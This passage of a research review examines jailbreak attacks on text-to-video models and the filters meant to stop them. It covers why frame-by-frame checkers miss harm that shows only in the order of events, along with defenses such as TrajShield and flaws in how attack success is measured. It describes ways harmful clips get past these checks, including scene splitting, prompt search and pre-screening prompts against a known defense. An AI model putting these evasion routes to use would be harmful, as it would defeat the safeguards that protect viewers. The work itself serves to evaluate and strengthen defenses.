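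risk at k = max(content, transition, prospect)

Content measures whether the moment is harmful by itself, and prospect measures where the story seems to be heading. Transition is the escalation score described earlier. If any moment's risk exceeds a threshold, TrajShield rewrites the story from the first such moment onward and leaves the setting and earlier events unchanged.

Zou and colleagues compared it with simpler defenses on 700 openly worded requests. The table again shows the share of requests that produced a clip judged harmful.

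| Defense | PixVerse 5.5 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 70.3% | 90.7% |
| Word list | 62.3% | 58.7% | 82.4% |
| Toxic-BERT | 45.9% | 34.6% | 68.3% |
| Plain rewriting by a language model | 31.3% | 42.2% | 51.6% |
| TrajShield | 15.6% | 16.0% | 20.9% |

For requests for sequential actions, the category closest to sequence harm, TrajShield reduced the average attack success rate across six services from 60% to 14%. It also held the success rates of several published attacks, including SceneSplit, to between about 6% and 21%. These results are good evidence that a language model can often predict what a harmless-looking prompt will produce.

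It isn't clear how well these results would hold in practice. Undefended requests succeeded on Sora 2 about three times as often here as in Lee and colleagues' test, so the two groups probably judged clips very differently. The published attacks also weren't designed to evade TrajShield. An attacker who knew about it could run the same kind of prediction independently and keep only the prompts it rated safe, much as TEAR did with text classifiers.

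One result suggests that prediction can even help the attacker. With no defense, attacks using sequential actions succeeded 28% of the time on Kling. When Zou and colleagues applied the defense without its final rewriting stage, that rate rose to 64%. Perhaps the remaining stages spelled out the missing events and so gave the video model clearer instructions for showing them.

### What honest users lose

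A teacher making a clip about preventing theft, a filmmaker, or a news editor reconstructing a real case may send almost the same description as someone who wants to glorify bicycle theft. Stating a purpose in the prompt doesn't solve this, because an attacker can state the same purpose.

Neither Liang and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues measured this drawback. Both tested the effect on honest users with 300 captions of everyday activities and found that the videos still matched the text and moved smoothly. But a filter has almost no reason to intervene on such captions. Requests for film scenes, news and lessons would be a much harder test.

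Rewriting can also fail these users without any refusal. Zou and colleagues give the example of turning a physical fight into a tense verbal standoff. That is fine for someone who only wanted tension, but a director who needs the fight gets the wrong scene and may not learn why.

Cao, Ding and colleagues' filter blocked 20.8% of harmless requests in risky settings, which is the best available measure of wrongful refusals. Suppose a service receives 10,000 such requests and 100 of them have a hidden harmful purpose. At the measured rates, the filter would stop about 22 of the 100 and refuse about 2,060 of the 9,900 harmless ones, or more than 90 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops.

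## Why checks on single frames miss it

If a provider lets a doubtful prompt through, it depends on its check of the finished clip. The standard frame checker scores each frame for harm and keeps only the highest score, so the order of the frames doesn't affect the result. Cao and colleagues proved that such a check can't distinguish a harmful sequence from a harmless one made of the same frames, and they measured how often harmful clips get through.

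### A proof with three frames

Take the three stills of the theft again, with the man's empty hands, his hand on the coat, and the wallet. Suppose a checker that scores every frame gives them 0.05, 0.31 and 0.12. The clip's score is

max(0.05, 0.31, 0.12) = 0.31

In reverse order, the man seems to return the wallet, and the score is

max(0.12, 0.31, 0.05) = 0.31

The other four orders also score 0.31, so the service delivers all six versions with τ at 0.45 and blocks all six with τ at 0.30. No value of τ lets it block the theft and still deliver the return.

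The same argument applies to a 97-frame clip. The checker scores each frame without regard to its position, so reordering the frames reorders the scores but doesn't change the highest one.

A provider might try to improve on single-frame checks with a video encoder, a network that summarizes a whole clip as a list of numbers, called features, for a classifier to score. The simplest design processes each frame separately and averages the results. Such an encoder might produce two features, for example.

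| Frame | Hand near the coat | Wallet in the man's hand |
|---|---|---|
| Apart, empty hands | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Hand on the coat | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Apart, with the wallet | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Averaging ignores order, so the average is 0.4 and 0.4 for both the theft and the return. A better classifier wouldn't help, because it would receive the same input for both clips.

The encoder could avoid this by keeping some information about the order of the frames. For example, it could multiply each frame's features by the frame's position in the clip (1, 2 or 3) before adding them. The wallet feature would then total 3.4 for the theft and 1.4 for the return, so a classifier could tell them apart.

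### Unsafe frames that fall between samples

The proof applies to a checker that scores every frame. If a checker scores only the frames at eight fixed positions, reordering the frames can move an unsafe one into or out of those positions and change the verdict. That change does not depend on whether the new order depicts anything harmful.

Suppose an openly violent moment lasts for ten of a clip's 97 frames and starts at a random point. A checker that samples eight evenly spaced frames would miss it about 30% of the time. Shuffling the frames of a missed clip would scatter the violent ones. The same checker would then catch at least one of them about 60% of the time, so it could block a scrambled copy of a clip it had let through.

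Cao and colleagues tested how often a missed frame explained the failure by regenerating their 107 harmful clips with the same prompts and seeds and scoring all 97 frames of each. As noted earlier, 35 clips had an unsafe frame that had been missed, and 72 did not.

Of the 25 clips from scene splitting, 13 hid an unsafe frame, compared with 6 of the 26 from unmodified requests. Perhaps a prompt with several scenes leaves less time for each moment, so explicit ones pass quickly. The numbers are small, so the difference could be partly luck.

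With four seeds per request, one in four unmodified requests for sequential actions produced at least one harmful clip in which every frame passed the check, so the 72 clips weren't just rare accidents. Rewording the requests made no clear difference.

The split also depends on the threshold τ, which is based on only 30 harmless clips. With a lower τ, some of the 72 clips would count as having an unsafe frame. Cao and colleagues tested the eight-frame check across the plausible range of thresholds. Even at the strictest setting, 27% of unmodified requests for sequential actions got a harmful clip through, and at the loosest, 62% did. They don't report how the split between hidden frames and harmless frames would change over that range.

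A better image classifier might also find something in the 72 that Q16, the frame checker, missed. Cao and colleagues tested this on a separate group of 29 saved clips that had passed Q16 on every frame. They showed the frames one at a time to Qwen2.5-VL, a much more capable model that reads both images and text, and it flagged 7 clips (24.1%). With so few clips, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 42%.

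The wording of the question may have lowered the 24.1% figure. For most of these clips, the researchers asked the model whether a single image depicted an unsafe action that emerges only from a sequence of frames, which, taken literally, no single image can do. A real moderator would ask whether the image breaks a particular rule, and might flag more images. The test still suggests that a stronger frame checker would miss many of these clips, but the figure isn't a reliable estimate of how many it would catch.

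### The cost of blocking both orders

A check that ignores frame order must treat a harmful clip and its reordered copy alike, but it could block both. Customers don't ask for scrambled videos, so the provider would lose nothing by blocking the copy too. This limitation matters in practice only if customers make ordinary, harmless clips whose frames resemble those of the harmful one.

To block the theft, the provider has to set the standard checker's τ below 0.31, which also blocks any harmless clip with even one frame that scores 0.31 or more. A clip of a tailor adjusting a coat or a friend brushing off snow might contain such a frame. This problem is broader than the one in the proof, because the rest of the harmless clip can look completely different from the theft.

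An encoder that averages its frames is less prone to this mistake, because the frames as a whole have to look similar. That can still happen with actions that have an ordinary opposite, such as opening and closing a door. In *Retro-Actions*, Price and Damen (2019) worked out what each of the 174 kinds of action in the Something-Something dataset looks like in reverse.

| Result of playing the action backward | Kinds of action |
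|---|---|
| The same action | 34 |
| Another action in the collection | 32 |
| A realistic action not in the collection | 28 |
| Something unrealistic | 80 |

In 60 of the 174 cases, an ordinary action becomes a different ordinary action. Price and Damen checked the 66 kinds in the first two rows by asking people to choose between a normal clip and a reversed clip of the same apparent action. For 64 of them, people had no clear preference.

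*Only Time Can Tell* gives a lower estimate from the same collection. It counted an action as dependent on order mainly if people's accuracy fell by more than 60% when they watched shuffled frames, and only 18 of the 174 kinds of action qualified. In Kinetics, a collection with many sports and hobbies, the threshold was a 40% drop, and 32 of 400 kinds qualified. Most everyday actions are recognizable from their frames in any order, so checks that ignore order work well for a lot of content.

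*Chirality in Action* (Bagad and Zisserman, 2025) measured how much information is lost by ignoring frame order when an action has an opposite. The study used real clips of both actions in each pair, such as taking a laptop and putting it down, rather than artificially reversed ones. CLIP, a widely used image model that Q16 also relies on, converted 16 frames from each clip into features. A simple classifier then learned to tell the two actions apart, either from the average of the features or from all of them in order. Random guessing would score 50%.

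| Collection | Averaged frames | Frames kept in order |
|---|---|---|
| Something-Something | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 63.4% | 71.6% |
| Charades | 54.7% | 67.7% |

On two of the three collections, averaging removed nearly all the information that distinguished the actions. A provider using such an encoder would have to block videos of a wallet being returned almost as often as videos of one being stolen. Even with the frames kept in order, the classifier was wrong about three times in ten, so preserving order isn't enough by itself.

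However, many harmful events do not look like ordinary events when played in reverse. Cao and colleagues limited their study to accidents, hazards and self-harm. A clip of a man falling off a ladder, when reversed, shows him rising through the air, and a provider could block that without losing anything customers want. The closest harmless clip is probably something like a man climbing down the ladder, which shares many but not all of the same frames. No one has measured how many ordinary clips a provider would lose by blocking everything that resembles an accident this closely.

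### Reading frames singly, as a set or in order

A check that considers all the frames together but ignores their order can still do much more than the standard checker. According to *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), a survey of the mathematics, any continuous function that ignores the order of a fixed number of items can be approximated as closely as desired in the form

ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(x_M))

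Here φ turns each item into features, and ρ turns the sum of those features into a result. If φ and ρ are expressive enough, such a check could learn to recognize cumulative harm, like the theft that ends with the drawer of wallets, regardless of the order of the shots.

| How the check reads a clip | Open violation | Cumulative harm | Order-dependent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame at a time | Can catch it, if it scores the right frame | Misses it | Misses it |
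| All frames as a set | Can catch it | Can catch it | Catches it only by also blocking harmless orders |
| All frames in order | Can catch it | Can catch it | Can catch it |

The table shows the best result each approach could achieve. A check that averages over a set of frames can miss an overt violation that the standard checker would catch, so a provider might run both.

### Receiving frames in order and using the order

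Most modern video encoders receive some information about frame position, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. For example, *Expanding Language-Image Pretrained Models for General Video Recognition* (Ni, Peng and colleagues, 2022) introduces X-CLIP, which extends CLIP to video. X-CLIP lets the frames exchange information and adds a marker of each frame's position before averaging them, so reordering the frames can change the result.

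Cao and colleagues tested whether X-CLIP's scores for how well a video matches a written description depend on the order of the frames. They took 168 real clips of six kinds of energetic action and shuffled the frames of each one eight times. The average score was 0.2429 for the real clips and 0.2430 for the shuffled ones. The probability that a real clip would score higher than a shuffled one was 0.499, where 0.5 is chance.

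This is weaker evidence of order-blindness than it seems, because the clips came from UCF101, an older collection of human action videos, and many of its actions are recognizable from a single frame. Price and Damen note that an earlier network lost no accuracy on UCF101 when researchers shuffled the frames. A shuffled video of someone riding a horse still matches the words "riding a horse", so even an encoder that detected frame order perfectly might give the original and shuffled versions the same score. Pairs of opposite actions would have been a better test.

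Bagad and Zisserman ran such a test on other encoders and found large differences. VideoMAE and VideoJEPA average their output, as X-CLIP does, but a simple classifier could use that average to tell opposite actions apart about 80% of the time on Something-Something. With InternVideo 2.5, accuracy was only 56%. On Charades, it was below 60% for all three. Averaging at the end doesn't necessarily destroy information about frame order if the network has already used that order, but a provider can't assume that an encoder has.

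The same uncertainty affects language models that accept video, which a provider might use to judge a whole clip. *Test of Time* (Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek, 2023) found that seven video-language models struggled even to tell whether one event came before or after another. *What Happens When* (2025) found that two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, kept more than 82% of their accuracy across nine benchmarks when the frames were out of order. This is partly because many benchmark questions don't depend on order, but the study also suggests that the models guess a familiar story from isolated frames.

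Models that specialize in facial expressions use frame order on a task where general vision-language models seem to ignore it. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), shuffling the frames reduced the specialized models' performance by 15% to 16% but barely changed that of the general models.

Models' habit of guessing a familiar story could cause moderation errors. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) gave seven models reversed clips as if they were normal videos. For six of them, 59% to 75% of the wrong answers were the correct answers for the clip played forward, compared with about 37% if errors were random. A moderation model with this bias might report whichever event is more common, regardless of what the clip shows. It could miss a theft that resembles an everyday exchange or flag a returned wallet as stolen.

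### What people objected to

Because their judge is a model, Cao and colleagues also had people rate clips. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 110 who passed every attention check. The workers rated 61 clips that had passed the eight-frame check but that the judge had labeled harmful, along with 64 harmless control clips from the same video model.

Each person saw the clips in only one of five forms, because seeing a clip in more than one form would have revealed the purpose of the study. They rated the harm from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a rating above 50 as a vote to block.

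| What people saw | Harmful clips blocked | Control clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Video in its original order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

These results are in effect the permutation test with people as the judge. For 35 of the 61 clips, most viewers considered the original harmful and most considered the shuffled version harmless. The opposite happened for two clips, and about five were considered harmful in both versions. Order-dependent harm therefore exists and isn't a quirk of the choice of judge, although each version of a clip had only six or seven ratings.

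Some viewers may have accepted the shuffled videos because they couldn't make anything out. Cao's team shuffled single frames, each on screen for a small fraction of a second. *Only Time Can Tell* reports that shuffled video is uncomfortable to watch and that viewers still try to connect the frames into movement. Its researchers therefore showed the frames alternately on the left and right of the screen, like a slide show. Smekal, Poyo Solanas and colleagues (2024), in *Differential contributions of body form, motion, and temporal information*, kept frames together in groups of ten to avoid flicker.

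People blocked the reversed videos even less often than the shuffled ones. Poor visibility can't explain this, because the reversed videos move smoothly. But a reversed accident may look absurd, which could make it seem less harmful than the same accident played forward.

For these clips, order mattered much more than motion. The eight stills help separate the two because they show the order of events without smooth movement. People who saw the stills blocked 59.8% of the harmful clips. Adding movement raised this by only about 11 percentage points, and some of that gap could come from differences between the groups, which had 22 people each. Reversing the videos, which kept the movement but removed the correct order, lowered the rate by almost 58 points.

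A sixth group that saw the same eight stills in scrambled order would have strengthened this conclusion. Eight stills show more content than one, so the increase from 9.8% to 59.8% combines the effects of extra content and order. The low rate for reversed videos suggests that the extra content did little by itself.

The stills were the same eight frames the frame checker had scored, so the checker's input already contained most of what people needed to recognize the harm. The service lost that information by scoring the frames separately and keeping only the highest score. A check could recover much of it without processing all 97 frames.

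Recognizing ordinary actions depends less on order. Smekal and colleagues showed students one-second videos of actors miming ten actions, such as peeling a banana. The students chose the right action 84.2% of the time for normal videos, 71.2% for scrambled ones and 62.8% for a single still. In a later brain-imaging experiment, *Disentangling dynamic information and temporal order processing of human action perception* (2025), Smekal, Poyo Solanas and de Gelder found neighboring brain areas that responded differently to intact and scrambled movement, which supports treating motion and order as separate kinds of information. The clips in the moderation study are unusual because a single frame conveys so little of their meaning.

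The single-frame result also helps show whether Q16 was right to pass the frames. People blocked 5.4% of the single frames from the 29 clips that passed on all 97 frames, about the same as for the controls, and 13.7% of those from clips with a hidden unsafe frame. But they saw only one frame from each clip, so they could easily have missed a bad frame elsewhere. They also answered the same odd question as Qwen2.5-VL.

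Q16 classified at least one frame as unsafe in 32 of the 61 clips. Cao and colleagues report the video results for all 61 together, so the 70.6% rate covers these clips as well as those with only harmless frames. Most of the clips came from a program that searched for prompts whose clips the judge would rate harmful and the frame checker would pass, so 70.6% isn't a typical rate for harmful requests.

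### From a rebuilt filter to a live service

Cao and colleagues took all of these measurements with a filter built from open-source parts, mainly on clips of about four seconds from LTX-Video. They also tried unmodified requests on four other open models, and for each model, 29% to 46% of the 40 requests produced a harmful clip that passed the eight-frame check. The weakness therefore affects more than one video model, but the researchers didn't test any commercial video models.

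A more capable video model could help or hinder a frame checker. It might render an accident so clearly that one frame reveals it, or it might make the whole sequence easier to follow while each frame still looks harmless.

Live services may also have checks that the proof doesn't cover, such as the one OpenAI ran on written descriptions of Sora 2's scenes. A description can preserve the order of frames in a single verb, since "takes" and "returns" can describe the same frames in opposite orders. This works only if the model that writes the description uses the order correctly.

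*Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes how Runway, a company that makes video models, checks frames while a user watches a video being generated and stops the stream if it finds a violation. Runway acknowledges that a frame can look fine and still be a problem in context, so it also checks the full video before the user can download or share it, though by then the user has already watched it.

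## How much the attack prompt matters, and how success is measured

The attack studies report that carefully designed prompts succeed on about 45% to 84% of requests, usually far more often than the same requests sent directly. But Cao and colleagues found no significant difference between elaborate prompts and direct requests under matched conditions. If direct requests work about as well, a provider gains little by learning to recognize attack prompts and should focus on checking the clips.

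### The same request in four forms

Cao and colleagues tested LTX-Video on 123 requests from T2VSafetyBench, 52 for sequential actions and 71 for coherent-context harm. They gave the model each request in four forms: the benchmark's own wording, a single paraphrase by a language model, a version split into scenes, and the best prompt from an automated search.

The search tried 13 candidate prompts for each request and rendered each prompt with two seeds. A candidate scored well if the judge found its clips harmful. It lost most of its score if the frame checker blocked the clip, and all of it if the prompt contained a banned word.

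The researchers then rendered all four forms with the same four seeds, none of which the search had used. A clip counted as a success if the judge gave it a harm score above 0.5 and it passed the eight-frame check.

| Form of the request | Sequential actions: share of clips | Sequential actions: share of requests | Coherent context: share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5% | 32.7% | 0% |
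| Paraphrase | 8.2% | 28.8% | 2.8% |
| Scene splitting | 12.0% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Search | 16.3% | 44.2% | 4.2% |

A request counts as a success if at least one of its four clips succeeded. If every direct request for a sequential action had the same 12.5% chance per clip, about 41% of the requests (1 − 0.875⁴) would have succeeded. The actual rate was 32.7%, so the successes were concentrated on some of the requests.

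The measured effect of scene splitting depends on whether successes are counted by clip or by request. Splitting produced 25 successful clips, one fewer than the direct requests, but those clips covered 20 requests instead of 17. An attacker who pays for each clip would see no benefit from splitting, while a study that reports the share of successful requests would show a gain of almost six percentage points.

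No form succeeded on more than 3 of the 71 coherent-context requests, so they provide very little evidence about the effect of wording. The comparison effectively depends on the 52 requests for sequential actions.

### How large a difference the test could have missed

Cao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares two methods on the same set of requests and ignores those on which both succeeded or both failed. Of the 123 requests, the search and the direct wording both succeeded on 8 and both failed on 88. Of the other 27, only the search succeeded on 18 and only the direct wording on 9. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant at the conventional 5% threshold.

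The search's success rate was 7.3 percentage points higher than the direct wording's, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 1 point lower to 15 points higher. The direct wording succeeded on only 13.8% of all 123 requests, so at the upper end the search would have more than doubled the success rate. The result of 12% therefore doesn't mean that the methods are equally good. For sequential actions alone, the interval is even wider, from about 7 points lower to 30 points higher.

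The test was also too small to reliably detect an advantage of the size it measured. Even if the search really does win two thirds of the requests on which the methods differ, it would win at least 20 of 27 such requests, the minimum for significance, only about 28% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the advantage would require roughly 70 such requests, or more than 300 requests in total.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their sample can't settle the comparison, although elsewhere they write that engineering the prompt "buys little". Their data much better support the claim that an attacker needs no special skill to get a harmful clip past this kind of frame checker, because the benchmark's own wording did so for a third of the sequential actions. It is still unknown whether skill would raise that share to 40% or 60%.

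### Scoring a prompt on the clip that selected it

An early version of the experiment rendered each of the search's candidate prompts with one seed, kept the best and reported the result on that same seed. The search appeared far better than the direct wording, succeeding on 46.7% of 60 requests compared with 11.7%. With new seeds and the full set of 123 requests, 7.5% of the search's clips succeeded, compared with 5.3% of the direct ones.

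A lucky seed can make an ordinary prompt look excellent. Suppose a search tries K wordings that are all equally good, and each has a probability p of producing a successful clip. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 0.075 and K = 6, this is 1 − 0.925⁶, or about 37%. For K = 13, the number of candidates in the experiment, it is about 64%. The measured success rate could therefore reach 64% for a prompt that works 7.5% of the time, even if the search didn't improve the wording at all. The observed 46.7% is lower, as expected if some requests almost never succeed.

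Seed reuse probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The rate for the direct wording also fell, from 11.7% to 5.3%, although nobody had selected a successful clip for it. The 60 requests in the early run may have been easier on average, or the direct wording may have done better by chance. If the search's figure had fallen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 46.7% to about 21% even without seed reuse. Seed reuse would then have inflated the figure roughly threefold, rather than sixfold as the two headline numbers suggest.

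The 46.7% figure is meaningful for an attacker who needs only one harmful clip, because they can keep the one the search found. But it would mislead an attacker who wants a prompt that will work again, perhaps on another service, and who should expect something closer to 7.5%.

SceneSplit stops at the first clip judged harmful, so Lee and colleagues measured whether any attempt succeeded. Their success rates of 69% to 84% don't show how often the winning prompt would work with a new seed. Cao and colleagues suspect the same of T2V-OptJail, which repeatedly refines a prompt with a language model and has reported success rates of 55% to 69%. An attack that writes one prompt and renders it once can't raise its success rate through repeated attempts.

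### Giving the direct request as many tries

The SceneSplit study did not give the direct request 15 attempts of its own, and research on language models suggests that this comparison could matter a great deal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2, an older chat model from Meta. According to their strictest judge, none of the requests succeeded when they sampled one response per request, but half succeeded at least once when they sampled 100.

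The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, another chat model. One rewrote the request repeatedly and could use up to 25 responses, while the other, DeepInception, wrapped the request in a fictional story and could use only one. Rewriting scored 64% and DeepInception 32%. When each could use up to five responses, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. This change also cut the number of separate starting points for rewriting from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

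In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the two numbers measure different things.

### What the studies count as success

Even with equal numbers of tries, the video studies would disagree about which clips count.

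| Study | Where the judge looks for harm | Tries per request | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A series of frames, scored together | Up to 15 | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Any single frame | 1 | None |
| Cao and colleagues | Eight frames in order | 1 or 4 | Clip passes a known frame checker |
| Fang and colleagues | The whole clip | Up to 5 or 10 | Clip matches the request and, in the stricter version, the danger persists |

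Chen and colleagues' any-frame rule is lenient in that a single borderline frame counts as a success. They acknowledge this, and also that their sampling could miss brief unsafe moments between frames.

Lee and colleagues' threshold is also lenient. They count a clip as a success if their judge scores it 60 or higher. The judge follows the instructions that Miao and colleagues wrote for T2VSafetyBench, which assign a 60 to a clip that partly meets the definition of unsafe content but may be ambiguous. Some of the successes may therefore be clips that the judge rated as ambiguous.

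Most of the studies also don't require the clip to show what the attacker asked for. Under the any-frame rule, an unsafe frame counts even if it is unrelated to the request. Cao and colleagues define harm in terms of a particular prohibited concept, but they gave their judge only a general description of the category. A request for one kind of accident could therefore count as a success if the clip showed a different kind.

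Requiring a clip to pass a frame checker can reorder the results. When Cao and colleagues counted only clips in which all 97 frames passed, the search succeeded on 36.5% of the requests for sequential actions, the direct wording on 25.0%, paraphrasing on 19.2%, and scene splitting on 17.3%. Under the eight-frame check, splitting had been ahead of the direct wording.

Over all 123 requests, the search did statistically significantly better than splitting on this measure (p = 0.035). This was the only significant result among several comparisons, so it could be due to chance, but it means the matched test doesn't consistently show all prompts to be equal.

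### Seven attacks under a stricter rule

Fang and colleagues proposed the most demanding measure in September 2026. They ask four yes-or-no questions about each try and multiply the answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

strict success = prompt passes × danger appears × clip matches the request × danger persists

An attempt fails if it scores zero on any question. The basic measure leaves out the last question. For a request to break a shop window, a clip of a street fight would fail both measures, and a clip in which the glass cracks for an instant might pass only the basic one. The paper doesn't say how long a danger has to last.

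They tested seven attacks on CogVideoX-5B using both measures. The table shows the share of the 70 requests with at least one success.

| Attack | Basic, ten tries | Strict, five tries | Strict, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempQ-Jail | 79.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| DACA | 72.9% | 43.4% | 61.4% |
| T2V-OptJail | 77.1% | 44.3% | 57.1% |
| BSB | 47.1% | 26.6% | 38.6% |
| SceneSplit | 35.7% | 12.9% | 24.3% |
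| SPARK | 25.7% | 17.7% | 21.4% |
| Endpoint prompting (*Two Frames Matter*) | 27.1% | 13.1% | 20.0% |

T2V-OptJail beat DACA on the basic measure but lost to it on the strict one after ten tries. After five tries, it was slightly ahead on the strict measure too. These gaps are only a few requests, but they show how easily a researcher could choose a measure that favors one method. SceneSplit lost the largest share of its successes under the strict measure, falling from 25 requests to 17.

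TempQ-Jail, the researchers' own attack, led DACA by four percentage points after ten tries, or about three requests out of 70. Half of its candidate prompts came from methods based on DACA and T2V-OptJail, so the result is little evidence that it found a new weakness.

Success rates were much higher when counted by request than by try. For TempQ-Jail, 11.0% of submitted prompts met the strict standard, but 65.4% of requests did within ten tries. For endpoint prompting, the figures were 2.2% and 20.0%.

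This experiment is good evidence that wording can matter. With the same model, filter and seed, the best attack succeeded on about 46 requests and the worst on 14. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. But Fang and colleagues didn't test the direct requests, so their results don't show whether any of the seven attacks worked better than asking directly.

The filter may explain why wording mattered more in Fang and colleagues' study than in the matched test. Their filter was a language model that blocked openly unsafe descriptions, so a prompt had to be mild enough to pass but specific enough for a small video model to show the event. In the matched test, the word list blocked almost none of the direct requests, so softening them helped very little.

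However, the experiment had no frame checker, so a clip with an openly unsafe frame could count as a full success. It also used only one seed, and a method whose prompts work one time in four might look very weak with one seed and quite good with another.

### How often judges agree with people

All of these measures depend on a judge, which in most of the studies is an AI model. Fang and colleagues don't name their judge, though they mention in their ethics statement that the researchers watched the videos to score them.

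Cao and colleagues compared their judge, Qwen2.5-VL, with the people in their viewing study. For videos in their original order, Cohen's kappa was 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the clips the judge labeled harmful, 87% were also considered harmful by a majority of viewers. Applying that percentage to the direct requests for sequential actions lowers their success rate from 32.7% to 28.5%. The true reduction could be smaller, since a request with two successful clips still counts as a success if viewers reject only one of them.

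The viewing study can't show how many harmful clips the judge missed, because it included none of the clips from harmful requests that the judge had rated safe.

It also can't show whether the judge was equally accurate for all four forms of the request. The researchers drew their sample from 64 saved clips, of which 54 came from the search, 8 from paraphrases, 2 from scene splitting and none from direct requests. If the judge tends to read too much into one kind of clip, the matched comparison could be biased without anyone noticing.

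As another check, the researchers had a second AI model judge every clip in the main test, and the two models agreed 81% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because when most clips are harmless, two judges can agree on most of them just by rarely flagging anything.

T2VSafetyBench shows that similar averages can hide important disagreements about individual models. For sequential actions, GPT-4o and human reviewers gave similar average unsafe rates across nine video models. But GPT-4o rated 54.5% of the clips from Pika, a commercial model, as unsafe, which made it the second most unsafe of the nine. Human reviewers rated 40.0% as unsafe, which tied it for sixth.

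Judges of other kinds of AI output make large errors too. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, a group of automated judges missed 16.4% of the responses that broke the rules and wrongly flagged 37.9% of those that didn't. With error rates like these, an attack that really succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed

0.10 × 0.836 + 0.90 × 0.379 ≈ 42%

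of the time. An attack with a true success rate of 30% would appear to reach about 52%. The judges would make both attacks look much more dangerous than they are, and would shrink the difference between them from 20 points to 9. No one has measured whether video judges are this inaccurate, but the example shows that a mediocre judge can make a real advantage hard to detect.

Comparisons between methods scored by the same judge are more trustworthy than the success rates it reports, as long as the judge makes similar errors for each method. Two studies of models that read images support this. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a person relabeled 250 responses and agreed with the automated judge on 80% of them. Using the human labels changed the estimated success rates by up to about seven points but didn't reverse any of the main comparisons. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated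 Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that four judges scoring the same stored responses agreed on which condition was safer, although the success rates they measured differed by a factor of two to four.

A judge can also be wrong about a particular kind of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. A judge that only looked for phrases of refusal counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, while one that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. In a sample of one model's responses, more than half only translated the request back into English. A video judge could make a similar mistake, for example by flagging any clip that moves quickly through several tense scenes.

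### Which differences could explain the gap

The number of tries probably explains the largest part of the difference between the matched test and SceneSplit's results. The matched test used a simple version of scene splitting, without the repeated revisions that produced about four fifths of SceneSplit's gain on Veo 2. With one attempt per request, Lee and colleagues also found only a small gain from splitting on Veo 2. They found a clearer gain on Hailuo, of almost 13 points, and the matched test was too small to rule out an effect of that size.

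The results also depend on which content is tested. The matched test covered only harm that emerges over time, but much of the attacks' advantage comes from sexual and gory requests, which services often block when worded directly. Chen and colleagues' results for sequential actions alone are much closer to those of the matched test.

| Service | Direct request | Endpoint prompting |
|---|---|---|
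| PixVerse V5 | 52% | 70% |
| Hailuo 02 | 56% | 62% |
| Kling 2.1 Master | 48% | 54% |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 60% | 64% |

Each percentage is a share of 50 requests, so on three of the four services the attack gained only two or three requests. The average gain of 8.5 points is slightly smaller than the search's lead of 11.5 points in the matched test, and could also be due to chance.

The frame checker may account for some of the remaining difference. Showing an event more clearly helps an attack on a model with no filter, but it can make the attack fail when the clip must also pass the checker. The search in the matched test seems to have adapted to this. Its clips had a lower average peak frame score than the direct ones (0.435 versus 0.482), but the judge rated them no more harmful overall.

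None of these factors easily explains one discrepancy. Lee and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both sent LTX-Video direct requests for sequential actions from T2VSafetyBench. In Lee's study, 50% of requests succeeded on a single attempt, while in Cao's, 12.5% of single clips did. Lee's figure comes from only 20 requests, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a fourfold difference. The frame checker in Cao's study must have removed some harmful clips, and the judges may have had very different standards. The two groups may also have used different versions or settings of the model.

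SceneSplit's results on open models vary just as much. It succeeded for 82.3% of requests on LTX-Video and 35.7% on CogVideoX-5B. The CogVideoX-5B test had a text filter, shorter clips, fewer tries and a success rule that required the clip to match the request. The filter can't be the main reason for the gap, because 84% of SceneSplit's prompts in that test passed it and led to a harmless clip. For pornography, the attack reached 85% on LTX-Video but had no strict successes on CogVideoX-5B within five tries. That category contained few requests, however. Running both groups' judges on the same saved clips would show how much of the gap comes from the judges and how much from the video models.

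## Checks that read the whole clip

Scoring all 97 frames would have stopped about a third of the harmful clips that got past the eight-frame checker built by Cao and colleagues. Catching the rest requires analyzing the frames together, and often their order as well.

| What the check has to do | Measure | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Find a brief unsafe frame | Score every frame | Harm that no single frame shows |
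| Combine clues from several frames | Score the frames together, in any order | The difference between a theft and a return |
| Use the order of events | Score the frames together, in order | An unsafe moment between the sampled frames |

Like the standard checker, an order-aware moderator that receives only eight frames can miss half a second of open violence, so a provider would want to run it alongside dense checking. The frame scores from the dense check could also help choose the moderator's input, for example eight evenly spaced frames plus the two or three that scored highest.

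### Telling a clip from its shuffled copy

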